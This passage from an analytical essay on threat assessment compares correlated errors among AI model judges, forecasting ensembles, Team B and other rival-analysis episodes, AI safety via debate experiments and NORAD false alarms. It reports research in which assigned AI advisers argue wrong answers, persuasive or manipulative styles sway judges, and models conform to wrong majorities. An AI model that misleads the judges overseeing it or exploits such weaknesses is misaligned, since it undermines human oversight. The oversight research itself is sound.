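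The judges also favoured models outside their own families that made similar mistakes. Among equally accurate models, all nine judges gave higher marks to those whose mistakes were more like their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The correlation was generally weaker for larger judges.

Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern, but they attribute it to the judge's own mistakes, so the judge needn't recognise its own writing. Without an answer key, a judge compares each answer with the one it would have given. It therefore accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. The judges in their study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. An agency that used an older model to check a newer one might reject the newer model's best work.

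The bias can be small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often three AI judges preferred feedback from their own model families with how often the other judges preferred that same feedback. Two judges preferred their own family's feedback more often than the others did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and the third preferred it less often, by 2.8 points. However, judging feedback on a story is partly a matter of taste, so two models have less scope to share a factual error.

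### Mixtures that helped

The best evidence for combining models comes from forecasting, in which models estimate the probability of future events. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. They tried every permitted way of combining five forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

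Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it from the group reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Gemini and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that removing either one barely affected the group's accuracy. This supports the idea that a somewhat weaker checker can be worth having if it makes different mistakes. But Aitchison and colleagues, who all work for a forecasting company, chose the best combination using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so some of its advantage may have been luck.

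In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used far more questions and learned each model's weight from separate data. They divided 70 forecasting models into 16 overlapping groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could equal the best one in their group. They found at least one such pair in 11 of the groups. But only 28 percent of pairs equalled the best model with learned weights, and only 6 percent did with a simple average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model made little further difference.

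The gains were more common in finance than in politics, which is closer to threat assessment. Peng and colleagues suggest this is partly because even the best models did poorly on the financial questions, some barely better than always answering 50 percent, so a partner had more errors to correct.

Other studies found no benefit. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the single best model predicted the success of new ventures better than every combination of models and people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that three copies of one model gained nothing from discussing a question. These results are compatible with the successes, because a mixture helps when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes, or when someone knows how much to trust each one. It does harm when one member is much better and the rest outvote it.

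Giving the checkers different tasks may be a cheaper way to get varied judgments than buying more models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 sets of instructions, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof, with the best single set repeated 12 times. The varied instructions produced less correlated votes and more accurate verdicts. Combining all 12 into one long set did not have the same effect. Kohli's rewordings probably failed to help because the judges were still answering the same question. With different tasks, one model might check only whether the dock worker could have seen inside the crates, while another checks the ship's route.

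### From exam questions to threats

These experiments don't establish how often two models would both be wrong about a weapons shipment. An intelligence file is incomplete and may contain lies, whereas an exam question contains everything needed to answer it and nobody has tampered with it. The models' errors may be less alike than in these experiments if they search separately and find different evidence, or more alike if both find the same planted web page.

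Real threats are also rare, which makes agreement between models weaker evidence of a threat. Gorbett and colleagues calculated that up to 37 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false, but their tests contained equal numbers of true and false claims. Suppose instead that 10 ships in 1,000 carry weapons parts. Two checkers that each wrongly flag 10 percent of innocent ships, with a correlation of 0.4, will both flag about 46 innocent ships. Even if they also both catch all 10 real shipments, 82 percent of the ships both flag will be innocent. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 50 percent.

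Benchmark questions are also neutral, whereas a minister may make it clear which answer would be welcome. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data with a known correct conclusion. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a wrong conclusion. An agency that picks its two checkers by their benchmark scores could therefore choose two that are swayed by the same hint.

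The few studies closer to intelligence work suggest weaknesses that models might share. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) reports on a comparison of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts, using the American intelligence agencies' own standards. The models did best at arguing clearly and considering alternatives, but struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. That combination is dangerous because good arguments would have made a report about Curveball more persuasive without making it more accurate. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined how models reasoned about a geopolitical crisis as it unfolded. The models were more reliable on economic consequences than on leaders' intentions, which Israel's analysts also misjudged in 1973 and 2023. Their reliability depended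 more on the subject of the question than on which model answered it.

The models in the four main studies are now old, and many were small, but some likely causes of their similarity remain because developers still train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them to exploit. Counting nine models' assessments of a threat as nine votes would be more reckless than assuming they are worth exactly two, though that assumption would also be wrong.

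### What would a direct test need?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether different models make the same mistakes. Spiro gave three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, many of them about geopolitics. He defined each error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

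That correlation is less alarming than it looks, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who ignored the questions and picked random numbers between 0 and 100 percent would both guess too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. If half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though their guesses were unrelated. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from older research on human crowds, but a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

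His data do show a shared bias that this problem does not explain. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On geopolitical questions they overestimated by about 7 points, almost the same as Metaculus's human forecasters did before ChatGPT appeared. The models may have learned this bias from human writing. If so, an analyst who asks a model for a second opinion could get an answer with the same bias as their own.

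No public study has yet tested whether different models make the same mistakes when they assess threats from intelligence reports. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 questions about 415 geopolitical and intelligence reports, but it tests whether a model can find information in a report, not whether it can judge if that information is correct. A proper test would use cases whose outcomes are known to the researchers but don't appear in the models' training data, which rules out famous cases such as Curveball. The case files would include fabricated sources, gaps in the evidence and several reports that originate with the same person.

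Each model would answer before seeing any other model's answer. In one half of the test, all the models would read the same file, and in the other half each would collect its own evidence, so that researchers could separate the effect of similar models from the effect of shared sources. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends reporting both. The researchers would also need to count false alarms and missed threats separately and use many cases. If two checkers with the error rates in the earlier example reviewed 50 false reports, there would be about two that both checkers accepted if their errors were correlated, and one or none if their errors were independent. That difference is too small to be sure of. With 500 false reports, the numbers would be about 23 and 5.

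A service choosing between AI models and human analysts should measure both the same way. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. But he simulated these panels by drawing answers at random from the hundred people who had labelled each item. Since the most common human answer counted as correct, a misconception that most people shared could never show up as an error. The people were also not analysts who had trained together and read the same cables. The American agencies that agreed about Iraq's biological weapons may have had little more than one effective vote between them.

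Some of the data for a comparison already exist. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on 422 cases that language models also forecast. Intelligence agencies could collect more of this data. By 2010, American intelligence staff with access to top-secret information were betting on future events in classified prediction markets, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. An agency could run such a market again with several AI models among the participants, asking about future events so that no model could have learned the answers in training. It would also learn how often its own analysts make the same mistakes, which no public study seems to have measured.

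## Do competing analysts and devil's advocates improve judgment?

A panel's vote uses only each member's conclusion. If the members argue first, one of them may produce a fact or expose a mistake that changes the others' minds. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that officials bring their disagreements to the American president in a structured debate, instead of settling them in private and sending up one recommendation.

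George believed that debate between rival advocates works only under certain conditions, which Renshon and Renshon list in *Foreign Policy Decision Making*. The advocates must really disagree, and none may have much more information, influence, staff or debating skill than the others. The president must take part, and there must be time for give-and-take. George counted access to the president as a form of influence. The head of Israeli naval intelligence in 1973 had a different view and good evidence for it, but he had no route to the cabinet, so he could not have served as an advocate in George's sense.

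A senior aide, whom George called the custodian, would keep the debate fair. In the ship example, the custodian would make sure that an analyst who doubts the dock worker can read the case officer's file and explain those doubts to the minister in person. The minister would act as a magistrate, hearing both sides before deciding.

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested multiple advocacy against four issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found its basic principles sound, but it produced no range of options when the advisers already agreed. The American agencies also agreed about Iraq's biological weapons. To hear other views, a leader whose advisers agree has to bring in someone from outside who disagrees or assign someone to argue the other side.

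### Team B

American intelligence badly underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders would not want many more than a few hundred intercontinental missiles, because that would be enough to deter an attack. In his chapter of the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, former estimator Raymond Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States was itself deploying more than 1,000 missiles for the same purpose.

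In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the estimates were still too reassuring. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Gerald Ford for a "competitive analysis". Director of Central Intelligence William Colby put off the request, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes what followed.

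Three outside teams, known as Team B, received the same secret data as the government's analysts. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied Soviet air defences. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later the deputy defence secretary, among those present. Members of the advisory board helped to choose the teams. According to its own report, extracted in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), Pipes's team was to find out whether the data would support a more threatening view of Soviet aims.

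The team found that they would. It concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West directly, and that the needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain them. In fact, growth in Soviet military spending had just slowed and did not pick up again for nine years. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

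Both sides also made forecasts that anyone can now check:

| Who made the forecast, and when | What they forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate, 1964 | Intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
| Official estimate, 1966 | Intercontinental missiles by mid-1976 | 800 to 1,200 | 1,601 |
| Team B, 1976 | Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |

The board was therefore right about the old estimates, but Team B, its remedy, made the opposite mistake. Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. He had worked on the arms talks that some of the board's members opposed, so he is not a neutral witness, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his politics. Team B also found it ominous that there was no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. American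 analysts later made a similar mistake about Iraq's missing weapons.

The Senate committee approved of outside review but found that the outcome of Pipes's team was "predetermined" by the choice of its members. The intelligence agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, which violated George's condition of equal resources. The two technical teams, however, had real give-and-take with the official analysts, and the committee judged their contribution constructive. Both sides could check claims about missile accuracy against test data, but nobody had comparable data on what Soviet leaders hoped for.

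Two senators defended the exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that anyone who wants to know why past estimates were too low will naturally recruit people who thought they were too low at the time. He added that a similar review in 1962 would have recruited sceptics about the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop denied that Pipes had written his conclusions before looking at the data. He also complained that the committee had judged the procedure but not who was right.

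Moynihan's argument justifies listening to such a team's reasons, but it does not make the team's verdict informative, because the board could have predicted that verdict before Pipes read any of the evidence. Wallop may well be right that the members were honest, but honest people chosen for their known views will still usually report them.

Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. Garthoff thinks that where later estimates moved towards its view, they did so because of new evidence. But somebody leaked the team's conclusions to the press, and by 1978 Moynihan could say that its view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* treats the episode as part of a longer dispute over who should write the estimates and how.

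The government's own estimates also generally overstated the Soviet threat in this period. A president who assumed that the truth lay between the two teams' estimates would have been wrong, because both were too high. Nobody had the job of arguing that the Soviet Union was getting weaker, and Garthoff suggests that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

### The Pentagon's own assessments of Iraq

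Wolfowitz was deputy defense secretary when the Pentagon produced another rival assessment, with fewer safeguards. After the September 2001 attacks, staff under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, reread intelligence reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda and drew their own conclusions. By the summer of 2002, their briefing described the relationship as mature and symbiotic.

One of their main pieces of evidence was a reported meeting in Prague in April 2001 between Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2007, Senator Carl Levin said that Feith's office had called this meeting "key" evidence even though the intelligence agencies doubted that it had taken place.

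The DoD Inspector General's *Report on Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (2007) found that the work of Feith's staff was legal and authorised but inappropriate, because they had given senior leaders what were really intelligence assessments without clearly showing where these departed from the agencies' consensus. They briefed the defense secretary, the CIA's director and White House officials in turn, but left out of the CIA director's version a slide that criticised how the agencies were judging the evidence. He therefore could not answer the criticism before the White House heard it. A custodian of the kind George wanted would have presented both sides to the same people.

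The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) rejected this, saying that the office's staff had critically reviewed the agencies' work for policymakers and had not produced intelligence. *IG Report* (2007), a Pentagon news story, emphasises that the inspector general's inquiry was the third to find the activities lawful. Policy officials need to be able to question intelligence, and the estimate of Iraq's weapons would have benefited from more hostile questions. But the office did not question both possible answers equally. Levin (2007), in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing*, accused the office of producing its analysis to help make the case for war.

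The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on attacks. The agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons, but they were closer to the truth about its links to al-Qaeda than the people who set out to correct them.

In both cases, powerful people disliked an assessment and supported rivals who were likely to reach a different one. This is hard to prevent, because a leader who is satisfied with an assessment has little reason to ask for another. After Team B, the Senate committee recommended continuing outside reviews but using panels that represent a broad range of opinion. If the board had chosen Pipes's team this way, the team would have included some people who believed the Soviet threat was smaller than officially estimated.

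### Assigned and sincere dissent

Nobody knows what Ford would have concluded without Team B, so such cases cannot show whether competing analysts help on average. Experiments can, though they usually involve much simpler questions. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments on two methods. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks a recommendation without proposing another. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Many of the experiments gave people an expert's report on a business problem, with or without a critique, and then scored their predictions or decisions.

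Schwenk found that people did better with a devil's advocate than with only the expert's advice. He did not find a similar advantage for dialectical inquiry, possibly because its rival plan gives people a second set of assumptions to accept, while a critique leaves them to think again. But the researchers had often written the critiques themselves, so participants always received a competent one. An office with a permanent duty to disagree will sometimes have no useful criticism to offer.

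Assigned critics also seem less useful than sincere dissenters. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a sincere dissenter in a small group with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. In a related study that year, Nemeth and her colleagues found that an assigned advocate led people to think of more support for their original view. These people may have felt that hearing the objections was enough to deal with them. Neither study tested whether people judged an uncertain fact correctly, so the results apply only indirectly to threat assessment.

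Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey came closer to the problems of intelligence work, because they studied what information groups look for after forming an opinion. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members initially preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use devil's advocacy, then measured whether groups sought mainly information that supported their preference. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence partly explained the difference, since people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to look for evidence against it. A sincere dissenter may therefore reduce how much an assessment influences the search for further evidence.

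Sincere dissent also deserves to be taken more seriously because the objection itself is statistical evidence that a report may be false. Suppose that one report in ten is false, and that an honest analyst objects to 40 percent of false reports and 10 percent of true ones. When that analyst objects, the chance that the report is false rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent, even before anyone hears the reasons. An appointed advocate objects to every report, so the chance stays at 10 percent unless the advocate's reasons raise it.

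Busy leaders often notice an objection but skip the reasons for it, and they learn little from the objection alone if the critic would have objected anyway. This could be one reason the warnings from Israel's devil's advocate unit had so little effect in September 2023. Team B had the same problem, even though its members were sincere, because the board chose people who were almost certain to object.

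Leaders can, however, avoid sincere dissenters. Carter approved the disastrous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran at a meeting held just after Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state and the plan's only sceptic, had left town. Renshon and Renshon note that a designated devil's advocate is always present but, unlike a real opponent, will probably not build a coalition to block a decision.

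They also describe a stronger kind of assigned critic, the Pentagon's traditional "murder board", in which experienced officers try to find enough flaws in a plan to kill it. The planners of the hostage rescue did not convene one because they wanted to keep the plan secret, so they reviewed their own work. Three decades after George's original article, he and a colleague, Eric Stern, concluded in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is seriously difficult to put into practice.

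### The analysis of competing hypotheses

One analyst can also try to argue both sides. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA officer Richards Heuer developed, the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the ship example, the front company would be consistent with both weapons parts and milking machines, so it would do little to help the analyst choose between them. Intelligence agencies have taught this method for decades as a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

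Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses have been disappointing. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

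In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same intake. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

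One likely problem is that the table discards too much information. A locked crate might be four times as common among weapons shipments as among ordinary ones, but it gets the same mark in both columns because it is consistent with both. Another is that one person fills in every cell, using the same assumptions about what evidence fits each explanation.

Mandel and his colleagues got much better results from simple arithmetic. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent across all possible answers, which the original figures often did not. Then they averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 percent, without requiring the analysts to discuss anything or play a role.

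### Two AI models before a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a version of rival advocacy for AI systems. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and then a person or a weaker model decides which is right. This would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. It depends on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

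Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six dots of each image. It named the digit correctly 59 percent of the time when the dots were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 89 percent when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the dots, one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one. The debaters therefore supplied evidence the judge did not have.

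In the most successful later experiments, the debaters also had information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one, and AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and logic. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

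Debate beat a single adviser in most of these comparisons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the researchers assigned the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and that human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the evidence that mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that judges agreed more with stronger advisers, which made them less accurate judges. These findings are a realistic warning about an analyst who relies on one persuasive chatbot. But assigning the wrong answer so often makes debate look better than it would against an ordinary adviser, who usually tries to give the right answer.

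*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without that disadvantage. One model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles to test five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge.

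Debate improved the judge's score in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points out of 100, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a single adviser.

Elasky and colleagues found that in each successful pair, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the judges' failure to check claims resembles the dispute over Curveball, in which a CIA official simply trusted the analyst who knew the case.

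A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference. A service that wanted this kind of check would therefore need only an answer, one independent critique and a judge willing to test it.

People seem to gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

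The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group started below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing between two answers. A group with an unusually low first score tends to do better the second time anyway. Presentation can also mislead judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which a more manipulative style of argument moved verdicts towards the side that used it by about 9 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

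Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study. When the researchers did not give the judges a starting belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. An agency would therefore need to test a particular AI judge before assuming that debate would improve its accuracy.

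### Vote first or talk first?

Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges' answers. When they treated the answers people gave after reading a debate as votes, the group was right 63 percent of the time, or 65 percent when they weighted the votes by confidence. Some of these people then discussed the question with one another, but their individual accuracy stayed at 62 percent.

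Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for judges in the majority. The researchers had instructed some of the judges to hold a true belief and others a false one. When the judges did not have to agree, a lone judge who was right gave way more often than a lone judge who was wrong.

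Panels of seven judges drawn from several models became more accurate during discussion, rising from 58 to 64 percent. On these mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to switch to the majority's answer when they were wrong than when they were right. Part of the advantage may come from which models were on the panel, since the mixed panels were already more accurate before they read the debate.

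*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why discussion between models may add nothing. Suppose three models each have a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer. Picture each model's opinion as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each model draws a ball, announces the answer and puts the ball back. It then adds a matching ball for each answer it hears from the other two.

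On average, a model receives 1.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones, so it ends up with 7.2 right balls out of 12, which is still 60 percent. The models have become more alike but no more accurate. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right 65 percent of the time. If the discussion continued until the models always agreed, their joint answer would be right only 60 percent of the time, because they would in effect have one vote.

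In this account, a good argument has no more influence than a bad one, because each answer adds one ball to the urn. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a rival theory from Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The disagreement is over whether models can recognise the better argument. If they can, right answers will spread faster than wrong ones, but if they mostly notice what the others have answered, the urn is a fair description.

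Several experiments suggest that models often respond mostly to one another's answers rather than to the arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a 2026 study, used five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and examined answers that a copy had kept when asked to reconsider alone. When the copy saw only another copy's answer, with no reasons, it switched to that answer 29 percent of the time. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of this convergence occurred even without arguments, when the models only reconsidered or saw one another's answers. An extra verifying vote corrected some errors before the debate but none after it.

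*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested small models on difficult questions in teams of ten copies. The copies conformed heavily even when each heard from only two others, and teams often voted down right answers that a member had already found. Small models may be especially prone to this, since *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker models deferred more to a wrong majority, while stronger ones sometimes corrected it.

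Debate between AI models can make their errors harder to notice even when it improves accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate gave a limited improvement over the first vote but consistently increased the share of questions on which all three models agreed on a wrong answer. Someone reading only the final answers would see slightly better results but much less warning that some were wrong. When intelligence agencies disagree, a footnoted dissent, such as the State Department's on Iraq's nuclear programme, at least shows readers that the question is open, and they lose that warning if the discussion has to end in agreement.

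### Different evidence or only a different instruction?

AI debate has worked most clearly when the debaters gave the judge new information, such as pixels from an image or passages from a story. Competing human analysts have also done well when they had evidence or expertise that the main assessors lacked, as the Energy Department did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Pipes's team, by contrast, had the same data as its opponents and differed mainly in its assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

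Elasky and colleagues' results show that a rival can be useful without separate evidence. In each pair, the critic was a copy of the model that had written the solution, and it had no information that the judge lacked. But it could find an input that made a program fail, and the judge could then work through that input. An instruction to look for faults is much more valuable when it produces a fact that someone else can check than when it produces only another opinion, as it did when copies of one model argued until they agreed.

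It probably also helped that the critic was free to agree. This meant its disagreement carried some information, like the honest analyst's in the earlier example, whereas a debater assigned a side will defend it whatever the evidence shows. Schwenk's review still suggests that even an assigned critic is better than none, provided the critique is competent.

Sincere dissent among people has a less obvious equivalent among AI systems. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, an honest difference of opinion was enough to change what a group looked for. The nearest AI equivalent may be a panel of different models, though the models' shared errors limit how much the panel can correct. An AI system that collects its own evidence might also search more widely if another model disagreed with it. The debate experiments did not test this, because the debaters argued over material the researchers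 had given them or knowledge they already had.

Threat assessment includes some questions that can be checked and some that can't. A critic can show that a tube has the wrong dimensions for a centrifuge, and anyone can measure it again. But in 1976 nobody could check what Soviet leaders would want in 1986. In the ship example, a second model told to doubt the dock worker might notice that he never explains how he saw inside the crates, and his case officer could then ask him. But if he was never on the quay and nothing in the file shows this, the model cannot discover it by arguing.

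## How could an AI system that assesses threats be divided?

A different kind of evidence can sometimes show whether a report is true when nothing in the file can. The American system for detecting a nuclear attack has relied on this since the Cold War. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that satellites first look for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then look for an object in flight. The military calls this dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A commentary on the defence news site Warrior Maven says this double confirmation is still required.

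Radars and satellites make different mistakes. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles when it had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine. Satellites look for burning motors, which neither the moon nor a spent rocket has. Satellites sometimes detect heat on the ground that resembles a launch, but that heat gives a radar nothing to track.

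### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian headquarters that interprets the sensor data. The screens were showing simulated data that somebody had put into the live computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to routine testing of an overloaded system.

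The data on the screen were meant to look like a large Soviet attack, so studying them more carefully would not have helped much. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The satellites showed no launches either, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). People were also more sceptical because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm at the time. NORAD took three minutes to recognise and correct the error according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, or six according to Gulf News. By then ten fighters had taken off.

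The next alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from land. Later, signs of an attack also appeared at the Pentagon's command post.

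Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could check the first point because the satellites and one of the radar systems sent their data directly to every command post, as well as to NORAD for analysis. Each post therefore had NORAD's conclusion and some of the evidence behind it.

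The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's finished analysis. NORAD transmitted messages continuously so that the other posts would know the line was working even when there was no attack to report. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages. Afterwards, engineers gave the routine messages a different format, added a display of outgoing messages at NORAD, and wrote software to check that each message matched the data used to produce it.

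On 6 June NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and caused another false alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to the president, reports that a program installed to recognise a repeat of the error did not immediately do so.

Even with a second sensor, officers had to notice that two displays disagreed and work out which to believe. Until that June, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, the new instructions required him to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting them.

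People also had to judge what a real launch meant. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the area where one was calculated to land looked unusual enough to bring senior officers into a conference. More sensors could have confirmed that the missiles existed, but could not have shown why the Soviet Union had launched them.

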